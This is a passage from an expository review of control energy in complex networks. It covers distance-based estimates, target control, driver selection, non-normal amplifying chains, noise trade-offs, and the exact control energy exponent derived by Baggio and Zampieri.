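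In the random network and the one with hubs, the path formula's prediction was close to the highest energy at each distance. In the regular network, the prediction was far too high for distant targets. In the power grid, it was usually too high and very rarely too low. Most pairs in all four networks needed only about a tenth of the predicted energy.

The formula can underestimate the energy because the endless path has nodes beyond the target, which send some of the signal back. The European grid has many dead ends, and a target at one of them has no nodes beyond it. The difference is small. With f = 1 and p = 7, the energy for two neighbouring nodes with nothing beyond them is 1,344 instead of about 1,290.

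The formula usually overestimates the energy because real networks offer several routes to the same target. To measure this effect, Klickstein and Sorrentino replaced the single route with b parallel routes of equal length. With p = 7 and five or more routes, steering the target took about as much energy as steering one that was a link closer on a single path. Five routes deliver five times the signal, which alone divides the energy by 25, and signals that travel back and forth along the routes reduce it further. But more routes also make the network less stable, and with enough of them the values grow without any input.

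They then estimated the number of parallel routes between each pair in a random network of 300 nodes by counting the nodes on the shortest routes. This lowered the predicted energy, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, but most of the true energies were still considerably lower than predicted, evidently because longer routes matter too.

### Distance in large networks

In many large networks, distances grow only in proportion to log n. If the energy for one target grows by a fixed factor g per link and the distance is c ln n, the energy grows as n^(c ln g). This growth is a power of n, so it is much slower than exponential.

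In Klickstein and Sorrentino's regular network, for example, each node has three links, so p has to be 4 for the largest eigenvalue to be −1. The path formula then gives a growth factor of about 14 per link. Doubling the size of such a network adds about one link to its longest distances, so the energy for the farthest single target grows no faster than roughly n^3.8. A network a thousand times larger could still need about 10¹¹ times as much energy. The exponent stays fixed only if p does. In networks whose hubs grow with n, stability requires a larger p, which increases the growth factor per link.

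Distance alone therefore does not explain why control energy grows exponentially with n in these networks. The energy needed to set all the nodes at once can grow exponentially even when every node is adjacent to a driver, because the nodes' responses are hard to separate.

The endless path shows this with only two targets. With p = 7 and f = 1, moving node 2 by 1 takes an energy of about 81,000. If the operator also has to set node 1, the worst-case energy for the pair is about 334,000, even though node 1 is on the way to node 2. For two targets at different distances, Klickstein and Sorrentino suggest replacing the smallest eigenvalue with the Gramian entry linking the targets, as a shortcut. In this example the shortcut gives about 12,000, which is less than the energy for node 2 alone, so it isn't a safe estimate.

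### Controlling only some of the nodes

In *Energy scaling of targeted optimal control of complex networks*, Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2017) kept the drivers fixed and reduced the number of target nodes. This approach, called *target control*, uses only the part of the Gramian whose rows and columns belong to the targets. The inverse of that smaller matrix gives the minimum energy.

Removing a target never raises the worst-case energy. Any target state of length one for the smaller set becomes a target state of length one for the larger set if the removed node is also required to end at zero. Any input that reaches this extended state also reaches the original one, so the smaller set cannot need more energy. Klickstein and colleagues prove the same result with a standard theorem on the eigenvalues of submatrices.

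In their three-node example, one driver brings all the nodes from rest to 1 with an energy of 382. If only the third node has to reach 1, the energy is 66.3, about a sixth as much.

For larger networks, they averaged over randomly chosen target sets and found that the logarithm of the worst-case energy rises roughly linearly with the share of nodes targeted:

**average log E ≈ constant + η × (number of targets / n)**.

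The slope η differs between networks. The linear law comes from simulations of networks with up to 1,500 nodes, while the algebra shows only that each added target multiplies the worst-case energy by a factor of at least 1. In the real networks plotted, the law held only when more than 10 percent of nodes were targets.

The slope was steepest in sparse networks with large hubs, which also need the most energy for full control. Making the hubs more dominant raised the slope ten- to twentyfold, while shortening the deadline by four orders of magnitude only doubled it. Real networks had steeper slopes than randomly rewired versions in which each node kept its number of links. The arrangement of links therefore seems to matter when only some nodes are targets, although Yan and colleagues found in 2015 that such rewiring hardly changed the distribution of energies for full control.

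A network that needs more energy than another for full control may need less for partial control. One electronic circuit needed more energy than a metabolic network when every node was a target, but less when fewer than about 60 percent of nodes were targets.

The calculations used software accurate to between 100 and 200 digits, so rounding did not limit them as it had limited Sun and Motter's. But in most of the simulations about half of the nodes were drivers, which is a serious limitation because Klickstein and colleagues suggest that relatively few inputs could control a large network if the target set is the right size. When they reduced the drivers from half of the nodes to a fifth, the slope η roughly doubled, which roughly squares the factor by which adding targets raises the energy. If targeting all the nodes instead of half had taken a thousand times as much energy, it would now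 take about a million times as much.

The proof of the 2013 bound for stable symmetric networks in discrete time still holds when the number of targets replaces the number of nodes, so the resulting bound does not depend on the size of the network. With a largest eigenvalue of 0.9, one driver needs an energy of at least 2.2 × 10⁸ to control 100 targets, whether the network has 100 nodes or a million. If the targets are a fixed share of a growing network, the energy therefore still grows exponentially unless the number of drivers grows too. To keep the energy low, an operator has to limit the number of targets per driver and choose targets close to it.

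### Choosing inputs for a target set

The best drivers for a few targets may not be the best drivers for the whole network. In *Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention*, Sato (2025) divides a fixed total input strength among candidate inputs. The Gramian for the targets is then the sum of the Gramians for each input i, each multiplied by that input's share pᵢ. The operator can choose the shares to minimise the average energy or to maximise the volume of target values reachable with one unit of energy. Both problems are convex, so any locally best solution is also globally best.

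For a symmetric network in which every node is both a candidate input and a target, the volume criterion gives every node the same share. The shares can differ when only some nodes are targets, because signals also pass through the rest of the network. In brain data from 88 people, Sato found that a simplified model with only the target nodes gave accurate shares for short deadlines. For long deadlines, its accuracy depended heavily on the criterion. In that version of the method, the candidate inputs are the target nodes themselves. The general version allows inputs and targets to be different nodes, which is the harder case for an operator with limited access.

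*Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention* (2026) goes further and weights changes of state according to what a task requires. It treats the starting and final states as random and minimises the expected energy of moving between them. If d is the difference between the final state and the state the network would reach without input, the expected energy is the trace of the product of W⁻¹ and the average of ddᵀ. A direction that needs a lot of energy therefore adds little to the score if the task rarely requires it.

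A more modest goal can also make the drivers harder to choose. Ballotta and colleagues review the problem of finding the fewest driver nodes that make the whole network controllable. Repeatedly adding the most useful node gets within a factor proportional to log n of the best answer. They also review the problem of finding the fewest drivers that can steer the network to one particular state. Under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method for this problem can guarantee an answer anywhere near as close to the best one, even if the network is allowed to miss the target slightly.

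## 2014 to 2019: networks that a few drivers can steer cheaply

The exponential bounds all assume, in some form, that the network cannot amplify signals much. Without that assumption, a single driver can sometimes steer a network of any size with very little energy. Some of the researchers who proved the bounds also worked out when this is possible, mostly in papers from 2014 to 2019.

### Chains that keep or amplify the signal

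The discrete-time one-way chain from earlier has the driver at its head, and each node passes w times its value to the next and keeps nothing. The Gramian is diagonal, with entries 1, w², w⁴, …, w^(2(n−1)). With w = 1/2, the energy grew exponentially, but with w = 1 the Gramian is the identity matrix, so the energy stays at 1 at every length.

With w = 2, distant nodes take less energy to steer than near ones. Setting the last of ten nodes to 1 takes an input of 1/512 and an energy of about 0.000004. The worst-case energy is still 1, because the input to the driver node is not amplified, but the average energy falls roughly as 4/(3n), where n is the number of nodes in the chain.

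The proof for symmetric networks fails here because it relies on old inputs having mostly decayed. In the chain of weight 1, an input applied n steps before the deadline is still at full size when it reaches the last node at the deadline, even though every eigenvalue of the network is zero. Eigenvalues describe only long-run decay, which in a non-normal network may not begin until the signal has crossed the whole network.

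The general theorem of 2014 allows for this through the eigenvector condition number κ. A one-way chain has too few eigenvectors for κ to be defined, but adding a weak backward link at every step makes it defined. Suppose the forward weight is 2 and the backward weight is 0.005. All the eigenvalues then lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so the network is very stable. If κ were 1, the theorem would imply that the energy grows at least 25-fold per node. But κ² grows about 400-fold per node, so the theorem's upper limit on the smallest Gramian eigenvalue rises 16-fold per node and does not imply that the energy grows.

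### Isotropic and anisotropic networks

In *On the controllability of isotropic and anisotropic networks*, Pasqualetti and Zampieri (2014) distinguished networks by whether their weights favour a direction. In an *isotropic* network, a signal travels about equally well in all directions, and with a fixed number of drivers the energy grows exponentially with the number of nodes. In a sufficiently *anisotropic* network, where signals travel much better one way than the other, the energy stays below a fixed limit however large the network.

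A line of nodes shows why. Suppose each node keeps a times its own value, passes c times its value forward and passes b times its value backward. Then

xᵢ(t+1) = c xᵢ₋₁(t) + a xᵢ(t) + b xᵢ₊₁(t).

Solving this for xᵢ₋₁(t) gives the signal that node i−1 must carry to make the nodes beyond it follow a given course. This signal is a combination of their signals, divided by c. If c is greater than 1 + a + b, the required signal shrinks with every link towards the driver, apart from what each node needs to reach its own target. The distant nodes therefore add almost nothing to the signal required at the driver. In the line with weights 2 and 0.005, the worst-case energy is below 4.1 at every length. In their slides from 2014, Pasqualetti and colleagues call this effect "spatial instability", meaning that the signal grows along the line although it dies out over time.

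The driver has to be at the upstream end. If it is at the downstream end, each link shrinks the signal to 0.005 of its size, and moving the farthest of ten nodes by 1 takes an energy of about 10⁴¹.

In *The Role of Diameter in the Controllability of Complex Networks* (2015), Bianchin, Pasqualetti and Zampieri proved a similar result for rings. If the links that close the ring are negligible, their condition also becomes c > 1 + a + b. In their numerical example, each forward link multiplies the signal by 1.12, and the worst-case energy with one driver stays within about 0.1% of 1 for rings of up to 100 nodes.

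They also argued that asymmetry alone isn't enough to make a network easy to steer. In a network without loops, each link adds half the logarithm of the ratio of its two weights to a running total along the path, and the range of these totals determines how large κ can be. If the stronger direction is random from link to link, the contributions mostly cancel, as in a random walk, and the total after 10,000 links is typically of the order of 100. The exponent in the bound grows faster, in proportion to the number of nodes, so the network still takes a lot of energy to steer.

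A consistent direction has much effect only when paths are long. In a binary tree, the longest path grows only as log n. If every link also carries a fixed fraction of its weight backwards, amplification along such short paths can't offset the exponential growth in control energy. Bianchin and colleagues conjecture that a network's diameter is key to how much energy it needs.

In continuous time, amplification can't keep the energy bounded if every node also decays. Baggio and colleagues show that if each of n nodes decays at rate δ, the worst-case energy with k drivers is at least 2δn/k, even in strongly non-normal networks. With 1,000 nodes, a decay rate of 1 and one driver, the bound is 2,000, though the actual energy can be far higher.

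### Networks whose nodes are about equally central

The words "isotropic" and "anisotropic" had no general definition that one could check on a given network. Bof, Baggio and Zampieri (2015), in *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, replaced them with quantities calculated from the matrix A. They considered discrete-time networks with no negative weights, in which every node can reach every other and the state doesn't grow without input.

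Such a network has one dominant pattern, which outlasts all others when the inputs stop. Let vᵢ be node i's share of this pattern, and let wᵢ be how much one unit of value at node i contributes to it. Then v and w are the right and left eigenvectors for the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix. The ratio wᵢ/vᵢ compares how much a node influences the rest of the network with how much the rest of the network influences it.

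Let σ₂ be the largest factor by which one step can multiply the squared length of the rest of the state, measured in suitably rescaled units. In a symmetric network, σ₂ is the square of the second-largest eigenvalue in magnitude. With k drivers, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian is at most

**[largest wᵢ/vᵢ ÷ smallest wᵢ/vᵢ] × σ₂^(n/k) / [σ₂²(1 − σ₂)]**.

If the network's largest eigenvalue is exactly 1, the theorem needs one more condition, which holds whenever every node has a self-link. The proof resembles the one for symmetric networks. Inputs from fewer than about n/k recent steps cannot reach every direction, and some direction they miss also contains none of the dominant pattern. Older inputs can reach that direction, but their contribution fades by at least a factor of σ₂ per step. The ratio in front accounts for the change of units.

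If all nodes are about equally central, the ratio is close to 1 and the energy grows exponentially with the number of nodes per driver, provided σ₂ does not approach 1. With 1,000 nodes, 20 drivers and σ₂ = 0.5, the worst-case energy is at least 1.4 × 10¹⁴ if the ratios are equal at all nodes, and at least 1.4 × 10¹¹ if they differ by a factor of up to 1,000. A thousandfold spread lowers the bound only as much as having ten fewer nodes per driver would, because 0.5¹⁰ is about 1/1,000.

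The ratio is easy to interpret in a network where each node passes on all of its value. Every wᵢ is then the same, and vᵢ is the share of time that a random walker would spend at node i. This share is closely related to PageRank, a measure of a web page's importance. If each link has the same weight in both directions and the walker chooses links in proportion to their weights, vᵢ is proportional to the total weight of node i's links.

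Bof and colleagues used this to study random walks on two kinds of random network. In networks with large hubs, the spread in centrality grows at most in proportion to n, which is slow compared with the exponential term. In these networks, the number of drivers must grow at least about as fast as n/log n to keep the energy bounded. In random networks without large hubs, it must grow in proportion to n. Simulations with different weights in the two directions showed the same pattern.

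The bound is weak when σ₂ approaches 1, as it does in large grids. For a cube of 10 × 10 × 10 nodes where a walker stays put half the time, the theorem gives no useful bound with ten drivers. The 2014 theorem gives a much stronger bound there. At least half of the eigenvalues are at most 0.5 and κ² is at most 2, so the energy is at least 10²⁹. The newer theorem is more useful for directed networks in which κ is unknown or extremely large.

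Bof and colleagues raised the possibility that unequal centrality might guarantee low control energy, but their simulations seemed to rule this out. To their surprise, when a third of the nodes were drivers, the energy was lowest with the drivers at the least central nodes. They could not explain this, but later work on energy flows suggests a reason.

### Slow modes and oscillators

Steering also takes less energy when the effects of a network's inputs decay slowly. For a single node in continuous time that decays at rate a, the minimum energy to move its state from 0 to 1 is 2a if there is no deadline. Lowering a from 1 to 0.01 reduces the energy from 2 to 0.02, but the process takes about a hundred times as long.

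*Minimum energy control for complex networks*, by Gustav Lindmark and Claudio Altafini, tested this on random networks of 1,000 nodes. They drew the link weights so that the eigenvalues filled either a disk or an ellipse squeezed towards the imaginary axis, where modes oscillate without growing or decaying. They counted the energy needed to move stable modes away from rest and to return unstable modes to it. The energy fell steadily as the eigenvalues moved closer to the axis, for every number of drivers and on all three measures they used. The same happened in sparse networks where each possible link had a 5 percent probability of existing.

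Slowness alone would not produce this result in a large network. Making every rate in a stable network a hundred times slower makes the Gramian a hundred times larger and every energy a hundred times smaller, but the energy still grows just as fast with the number of nodes. In the squeezed ellipses, the modes decay more slowly but keep their different frequencies, so one input can steer them separately, as in Penzl's example.

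This is clearest in a network of oscillators without friction, such as masses joined by springs. The Gramian's diagonal entries are integrals of squared oscillations, so they grow in proportion to the time allowed. The entries linking two modes of different frequency are integrals of products that keep changing sign, so they stay bounded. After enough time the Gramian is nearly diagonal, and the energy falls in inverse proportion to the time allowed. That time must be long compared with the inverse of the gap between neighbouring frequencies, so a network with many similar frequencies needs a long time.

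Lindmark and Altafini recall a counterpart to Kalman's early result on inputs of limited size. Such inputs can move a controllable network from any state to any other in finite time only if all its eigenvalues have zero real part.

Power grids are a practical example, because a standard model treats them as weakly damped oscillators. Lindmark and Altafini varied the damping over four orders of magnitude in several grids, including the North European one, and control energy always rose with damping. Well-chosen drivers still required orders of magnitude less energy than random ones. In a network of oscillators, one good rule was to apply the control to the lightest masses.

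### Drivers that send more than they receive

The same study proposes a general rule for directed networks, which is to drive the nodes with the highest ratio of total outgoing link weight to total incoming link weight. In random networks of 1,000 nodes with 1 percent of the possible links, this more than halved the worst-case energy compared with choosing drivers at random. In networks with large hubs and more unequal ratios, it lowered the energy by about two orders of magnitude.

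Lindmark and Altafini also tried the rule on 12 real networks, from 70 high-school students to 5,042 members of an online community. They first used matching to choose enough drivers to make each network controllable, and then added half of the remaining nodes as extra drivers. Choosing the extra drivers with the highest ratios often gave a worst-case energy several orders of magnitude lower than choosing them at random. But more than half of the nodes were then drivers, so the experiment does not show that a few well-placed drivers would be enough.

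They also report a paradox in a network of 1,572 US airports. The highest-ranked nodes gave a lower computed energy than an equal number chosen by matching, even though the ranked set did not make the network controllable. The worst-case energy for an uncontrollable network is infinite because its smallest Gramian eigenvalue is zero, so the small positive eigenvalue they computed was presumably rounding error. The comparison shows that the matching drivers left the network close to uncontrollable, but it isn't good evidence that the ranked drivers did better in the worst case.

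Lindmark and Altafini (2018), in *The role of non-normality for control energy reduction in network controllability problems*, gave the rule a firmer basis. For each node, they calculated two quantities in discrete time:

- p is the sum of the squared responses of all nodes to a unit pulse at this node.
- q is the sum of this node's squared responses to unit pulses at every node in turn.

A good driver has a high p, meaning it moves the rest of the network, and a low q, meaning other drivers can hardly move it. In a normal network, p and q are equal at every node, so the nodes with the most influence are also the easiest for others to move, and no node has both a high p and a low q. In a non-normal network, p and q differ, so the operator can choose nodes whose p is much higher than their q.

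Their six-node example shows how much the choice matters with two drivers:

| How the drivers are chosen | Drivers | Trace of W | Worst-case energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest p | 2 and 4 | 6.03 | infinite |
| Highest p − q | 1 and 4 | 5.65 | about 900 |
| Highest p/q | 1 and 3 | 3.96 | 3.9 |

Node 1 has no incoming links, so the network is uncontrollable unless node 1 is a driver. Node 3 receives almost no input, so the network can be controlled without making it a driver, but this takes a lot of energy. The trace of W ranks the three choices in the reverse of their correct order for worst-case energy.

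More generally, for any undriven node, the worst-case energy is at least the reciprocal of the energy that node receives from pulses at all the other nodes. This probably explains why the least central nodes made the best drivers in the simulations by Bof and colleagues. Those nodes received the least energy, so they were the hardest to move indirectly.

Lindmark and Altafini then tested the rankings on networks of 500 nodes, scaled so that the largest eigenvalue was 0.9, and averaged the results over 1,000 networks of each kind. Where links were evenly spread, the ranked drivers were visibly better than random ones, but the improvement was limited. In networks with large hubs, which are more non-normal, using ranked drivers instead of random ones reduced the worst-case energy by about three orders of magnitude. These networks still needed more energy in the worst case than the evenly linked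 ones, because a larger share of their nodes received almost nothing from others. Non-normality can therefore increase the number of nodes that have to be drivers, even though it provides better drivers to choose from.

### Designing a network for a chosen energy

For some networks, a designer can set the energy needed to move each node exactly. Zhao and Pasqualetti (2017), in *Discrete-Time Dynamical Networks with Diagonal Controllability Gramian*, looked for connected networks with positive weights in which no two nodes' responses overlap, so that moving one node doesn't require correction at another. With one input, the only such networks are a one-way chain and a one-way chain with an extra link from its last node back to any node in the chain, including itself. With several inputs, the nodes that each input can reach must form one of these two shapes, and every node must be within reach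 of some input.

In a one-way chain, the energy for node i is one over the product of the squared weights on the path to it. For the nodes to need energies ε₁ = 1, ε₂, ε₃ and so on, the link into node i must therefore have a weight of √(εᵢ₋₁/εᵢ). Equal energies require weights of 1. If the last node is to need 100 times as much energy as the one before it, its incoming link must have a weight of 0.1. A second article, Zhao and Pasqualetti's *Networks with diagonal controllability Gramian* (2019), covers the same conditions, along with design algorithms.

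High control energy is useful for some nodes. If random noise enters through the driver, the long-run variance of each node in such a network is one over its control energy, so Zhao and Pasqualetti suggest giving a high energy to any node that should be robust against disturbances.

### The price in noise

This trade-off also holds for Gramians that are not diagonal. Lindmark and Altafini note that if independent noise of unit variance enters at the drivers at every step, the covariance matrix of the node values is the Gramian. Along each eigenvector of the Gramian, the variance is the eigenvalue and the control energy is its reciprocal. A direction that takes a millionth of the energy to steer along therefore has a million times the variance.

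The following table compares three one-way chains of ten nodes. The last column gives the typical fluctuation of the tenth node when independent noise of unit size enters at every node.

| Link weight | Energy to set node 10 to 1 | Unit disturbance at the head, on arrival at node 10 | Typical fluctuation of node 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 262,144 | 1/512 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.000004 | 512 | 591 |

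In the chain of weight 2, an operator who wants the last node accurate to 0.1 must control the head to within 0.0002. Feedback from the head does little against a disturbance that enters halfway down, because the correction travels at the same speed as the disturbance and never catches up. The chain of weight 1 is a reasonable compromise, because its control energy does not grow and its noise grows only as the square root of the length.

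Errors in the link weights also build up. If every link in a chain of 100 nodes is 1 percent stronger than the operator believes, the signal at the last node is 2.7 times as large as intended. This factor is the same for any link weight, including 1, so low control energy doesn't guarantee that an input calculated in advance will work.

A strongly amplifying chain is also easy to destabilize. Zhao and Pasqualetti's stability condition implies that a chain with a link from its end back to its start is stable only if the product of the weights around the loop is below 1. With ten nodes and a weight of 2 on each forward link, a return link of 1/512 is enough to destroy stability. With 100 nodes, a return link of about 10⁻³⁰ is enough. A real network like this could remain stable only if almost nothing flowed back.

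### What high non-normality implies for real networks

The exponential bounds may be uninformative for the real networks that scored close to 1 on the non-normality index of Asllani, Lambiotte and Carletti. But a high score does not mean that a network takes little energy to steer. All three chains in the table would score 1, because the index compares the sizes of the eigenvalues and the weights, and every eigenvalue of a one-way chain is zero. The energy needed to steer the last node still differs by a factor of about 70 billion between the chains with weights of 1/2 and 2.

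One-way networks also tend to branch, and a driver at the top can't steer branches independently if they respond alike. The map of gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli* that Lindmark and Altafini used has almost no closed loops, and 1,472 of its 1,623 nodes have to be drivers just to make it controllable. A 128-node food web from Florida needs 30 drivers. The networks that one driver can steer with bounded energy are mostly lines, rings and similar shapes with a consistent direction. In slides from 2023, Baggio and colleagues still call a general characterization of non-normality in terms of the network "quite elusive".

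## 2022 and 2023: the growth rate calculated exactly

Lower bounds on control energy can be far below the true value. One example is a line of nodes in continuous time, with a driver at one end, in which each node decays at rate 3 and two-way links of weight 1 join neighbours. A general bound that Baggio and colleagues presented in a talk on their 2022 review implies that each added node multiplies the worst-case energy by at least about 1.5. Beckermann and Townsend's theorem raises this minimum factor to about 27. The true factor in long lines is about 62.

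That last number comes from a formula that Giacomo Baggio and Sandro Zampieri developed in two conference papers in 2022 and a journal article in 2023. The formula gives the exact growth rate for many networks with one driver.

### Difficult and easy families

A growth rate describes a family of networks of increasing size, such as lines of every length. In *Control Energy Exponents in Large-Scale Networks*, Baggio (2023) considers families of stable networks in continuous time, with no deadline and a number of drivers that stays below a fixed limit. A family is *difficult to control* if the worst-case energy grows at least exponentially with the number of nodes n, and *easy to control* otherwise.

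This definition of "easy" is looser than the one Bianchin and colleagues used in 2015, which required the energy to stay below a fixed limit however large the network. The looser definition makes sense in continuous time. If all the nodes in a family of networks decay at a fixed rate, the worst-case energy grows at least in proportion to n, so the family cannot meet the 2015 standard.

Baggio's main theorem is that any of these families is difficult to control, wherever the drivers are, if it meets two conditions. Its eigenvector condition number must grow no faster than some power of n, and its eigenvalues must stay in a fixed, bounded region strictly to the left of the imaginary axis.

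The first condition lets a network become less normal as it grows, but not so fast that amplification could offset exponential growth in control energy. The second keeps the modes from decaying ever more slowly and limits how fast they can decay or oscillate. A fixed region cannot contain an unlimited number of widely spaced frequencies, the feature that made Penzl's oscillating system easy to steer. The theorem does not cover networks whose hubs grow without limit, because their fastest decay rates eventually leave any fixed region.

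A small example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose that each link in a line passes its signal forward with weight 1 and backward with weight −1, and that only the driver node decays, at rate 1/2. For a stable network, the Gramian W is the solution of

AW + WAᵀ = −BBᵀ.

In this line the links cancel in A + Aᵀ, leaving only an entry of −1 at the driver. The sum therefore equals −BBᵀ, so W is the identity matrix and the worst-case energy is 1 at every length. The theorem does not apply to this family because the real parts of its n eigenvalues add up to −1/2, so some of them must approach zero as n grows. Control takes more time as the line grows, because signals have to cross it and the slow modes take longer to settle.

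### The control energy exponent

The *control energy exponent* ρ is the rate at which the logarithm of the worst-case energy grows per added node. In a large network, one more node multiplies the energy by about e^ρ. The average energy has the same exponent, because it differs from the worst case by a factor of at most n.

Baggio and Zampieri (2023), in *Controllability of Large-Scale Networks*, derived a formula for ρ with one driver. For symmetric networks, it follows from the exact energy needed to set one mode and leave the others at zero. Apart from a factor in front, that energy is a product of terms [(λᵢ + λⱼ)/(λᵢ − λⱼ)]² over all other modes j. Its logarithm, divided by n, is twice the average of ln|(λᵢ + λⱼ)/(λᵢ − λⱼ)|. As the network grows, its eigenvalues settle into a density φ and the average becomes an integral. The most demanding mode determines the exponent:

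**ρ = 2 max over λ of ∫ ln|(λ + μ)/(λ − μ)| φ(μ) dμ**.

The maximum runs over the region that the eigenvalues fill.

The formula requires both conditions of the theorem: a reasonably regular limiting density and *robust controllability*. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) introduced robust controllability for families of networks. Under this condition, the smallest change to A and B that would make the network uncontrollable shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n.

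Without this condition, the factor in front of the product, 2|λᵢ|/vᵢ², could dominate. Here |λᵢ| is the decay rate of mode i and vᵢ is the driver's entry in that mode. In a line with an odd number of nodes and a driver in the middle, about half of the modes have vᵢ = 0. The energy is then infinite, although the eigenvalues are the same as with a driver at the end. Robust controllability keeps every vᵢ large enough that the factor doesn't affect the exponent.

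A network can be robustly controllable and still need an enormous amount of energy. Tsiamis and Pappas studied how many measurements it takes to learn the links of an unknown network. They proved that for some robustly controllable families, this number grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ when the inputs have limited energy, whatever method the observer uses. An operator who doesn't know the weights of such a network therefore needs either exponentially many measurements or exponentially large inputs to learn them before starting to steer it.

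### The symmetric line

In the line with decay rate 3 and link weight 1, the eigenvalues lie between −5 and −1 and crowd towards both ends of that interval. Their density is

φ(λ) = 1/(π√(4 − (λ + 3)²)).

With this density, the average of ln|λ − μ| is the same for every λ in the interval and equals the logarithm of the interval's capacity, the quantity that Olshevsky used. An interval of length 4 has capacity 1, so this average is zero. The average of ln|λ + μ| is largest for the fastest mode, λ = −5, where it is ln(4 + √15), or about 2.06. The exponent is twice this, about 4.13, so each added node multiplies the worst-case energy by (4 + √15)², or about 62.

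The worst-case energy grows more slowly than this in short lines. It is 6 with one node, about 210 with two and 8,300 with three, so adding the second and third nodes multiplies it by about 35 and 39. Baggio plots the logarithm of the energy, divided by n, for lines of up to 100 nodes, next to the predicted exponent. For 100 nodes, the exact product formula gives about 4.04, slightly below the predicted 4.13, and an energy of more than 10¹⁷⁵.

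Baggio and Zampieri also analyze a measure based on the determinant of the Gramian, which corresponds to the volume of states reachable with one unit of energy. For the line, this measure implies that the geometric mean of the energies along the Gramian's axes grows about 5.6-fold per node. Yan and colleagues had estimated in 2015 that the energies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which would make the factor the square root of 62, or about 7.9. Their estimate was roughly right for this network, but a little too high for the typical axis.

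The line also allows a direct comparison with Klickstein and Sorrentino's distance formula. If only the last node has to reach a target, the energy grows about 6.9-fold per link. Requiring every node to reach a target raises this to 62-fold. As the decay rate falls towards 2, where the line would stop being stable, the factor for the last node alone falls to 1, but the factor for all the nodes falls only to about 34.

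Moving the driver separates the two effects even more clearly. In a line of 100 nodes, moving it from the end to the middle cuts the longest distance from 99 links to 50 and lowers the energy for the farthest single target by a factor of roughly 10⁴¹. But the worst-case energy for all the nodes is more than 10¹⁷⁵, and the move can lower it by a factor of at most about 1,000, because only the entries vᵢ change in the product formula.

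### A one-way chain that leaks

The theorem doesn't cover one-way chains, which have only one independent eigenvector. In discrete time, a chain with weights of 1 needed no more energy as it grew. Baggio's first example is the continuous-time version, in which each node decays at rate δ and passes its value on with weight α:

dxᵢ/dt = −δxᵢ + αxᵢ₋₁.

This chain is difficult to control at every link strength. Its Gramian is a rescaled table of the numbers in Pascal's triangle, which has an exact inverse. The worst-case energy grows by a factor of (1 + 2δ/α)² per node. With a decay rate of δ = 1, the factor is 9 at link weight α = 1, 4 at α = 2 and 2.25 at α = 4. It approaches 1 as the links get stronger but always stays above it.

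Amplification makes the last node easy to move. With ten nodes and a weight of 4, bringing the last node to 1 takes an energy of only about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the other nodes can end in any state, but bringing the fourth node to 1 and all the others to zero takes 373. With a weight of 1, bringing the last node to 1 takes about 11 if the others are again left free, while bringing the seventh node to 1 and the rest to zero takes 65 million.

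The leaky chain behaves differently from the discrete-time chain because a pulse spreads out as it travels, rather than sitting at one node at a time. Neighbouring nodes respond with broad, overlapping curves. Stronger links make these curves taller without making them narrower, so separating neighbours still takes large inputs that mostly cancel.

### Every node next to the driver

Distance cannot explain high control energy in a complete network, where every node links directly to every other. Baggio studied a symmetric version with random link weights and a decay rate of 3. The weights shrink as the network grows, so the eigenvalues stay between about −4.4 and −1.6. If the random numbers used to set the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives an exponent of about 5.29. Each added node then multiplies the worst-case energy by about 198, so adding ten nodes multiplies it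 by about 10²³.

Moving only one node takes much less energy. If the other nodes may end in any state, moving a node with an average response to the driver takes an energy of about 180n, or 18,000 in a network of 100 nodes. This energy grows with n only because the individual links get weaker as the network gets larger.

The nodes are hard to set separately because they all respond in nearly the same way. To a first approximation, a short pulse at the driver gives every other node the same curve, te^(−3t), multiplied by that node's link weight. If this were the whole response, the nodes would keep fixed ratios to each other whatever the input. Only the weaker signals that arrive through other nodes make the curves differ in shape. The result fits Bianchin and colleagues' finding that networks with short diameters tend to be difficult to control.

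The two laws give very different answers for the same networks:

| Network with one driver | Energy to move the farthest node alone | Worst-case energy for all nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric line, decay rate 3, weight 1 | grows 6.9-fold per node | grows 62-fold per node |
| One-way chain, decay rate 1, weight 1 | grows as √n | grows 9-fold per node |
| One-way chain, decay rate 1, weight 4 | falls 16-fold per node | grows 2.25-fold per node |
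| Complete symmetric random network, decay rate 3 | grows in proportion to n | grows 198-fold per node |

The energy in the second column depends on how much of the signal reaches the target. The third column also includes the energy needed to make nodes with similar responses end at different values. Controlling a single target doesn't require this extra energy, so shortening the path to it helps a great deal, but a shorter path may help very little when an operator wants to set every node.

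Baggio also applied the formula to a complete random network whose links are not symmetric. Its eigenvalues fill a disk of radius 1 centered at −3, which gives an exponent of about 4.61, or about 100-fold growth per node. This result is less certain than the others because Baggio marks both near-normality and robust controllability with a question mark for this network.

### Several drivers

The formula's main limitation is that it applies only to networks with one driver. In that case the Gramian, written in terms of modes, is a matrix with a known inverse, rescaled by the entries vᵢ. The Gramian for several drivers is a sum of such matrices, and nobody has a general formula for the inverse of that sum. Baggio listed the case of several drivers as ongoing work in September 2023.

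Symmetry solves some special cases, such as a line with a driver at each end. The sum of the two inputs moves only the modes that are the same in both directions, and their difference moves only the rest. Each combination controls half of the modes, with the same density of eigenvalues as before. The exponent is therefore exactly half as large, and the energy grows about 7.9-fold per node instead of 62-fold. This agrees with the e^(n/k) law from 2015, and it seems reasonable to guess that k well-placed drivers usually divide the exponent by k. But a general formula would also have to account for badly placed drivers, which can leave a network uncontrollable no matter how many there are.

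For other cases there are only bounds. Beckermann and Townsend's theorem implies that the exponent for the line is at least 3.29/k, compared with a guess of 4.13/k. Tsiamis and Pappas proved an upper bound on the control energy of robustly controllable networks in discrete time. The bound depends on the fewest steps the drivers need to reach every state, which is never below n/k. They say the bound may be loose, but it shows that how fast the energy can grow depends more on this number of steps than on n itself.

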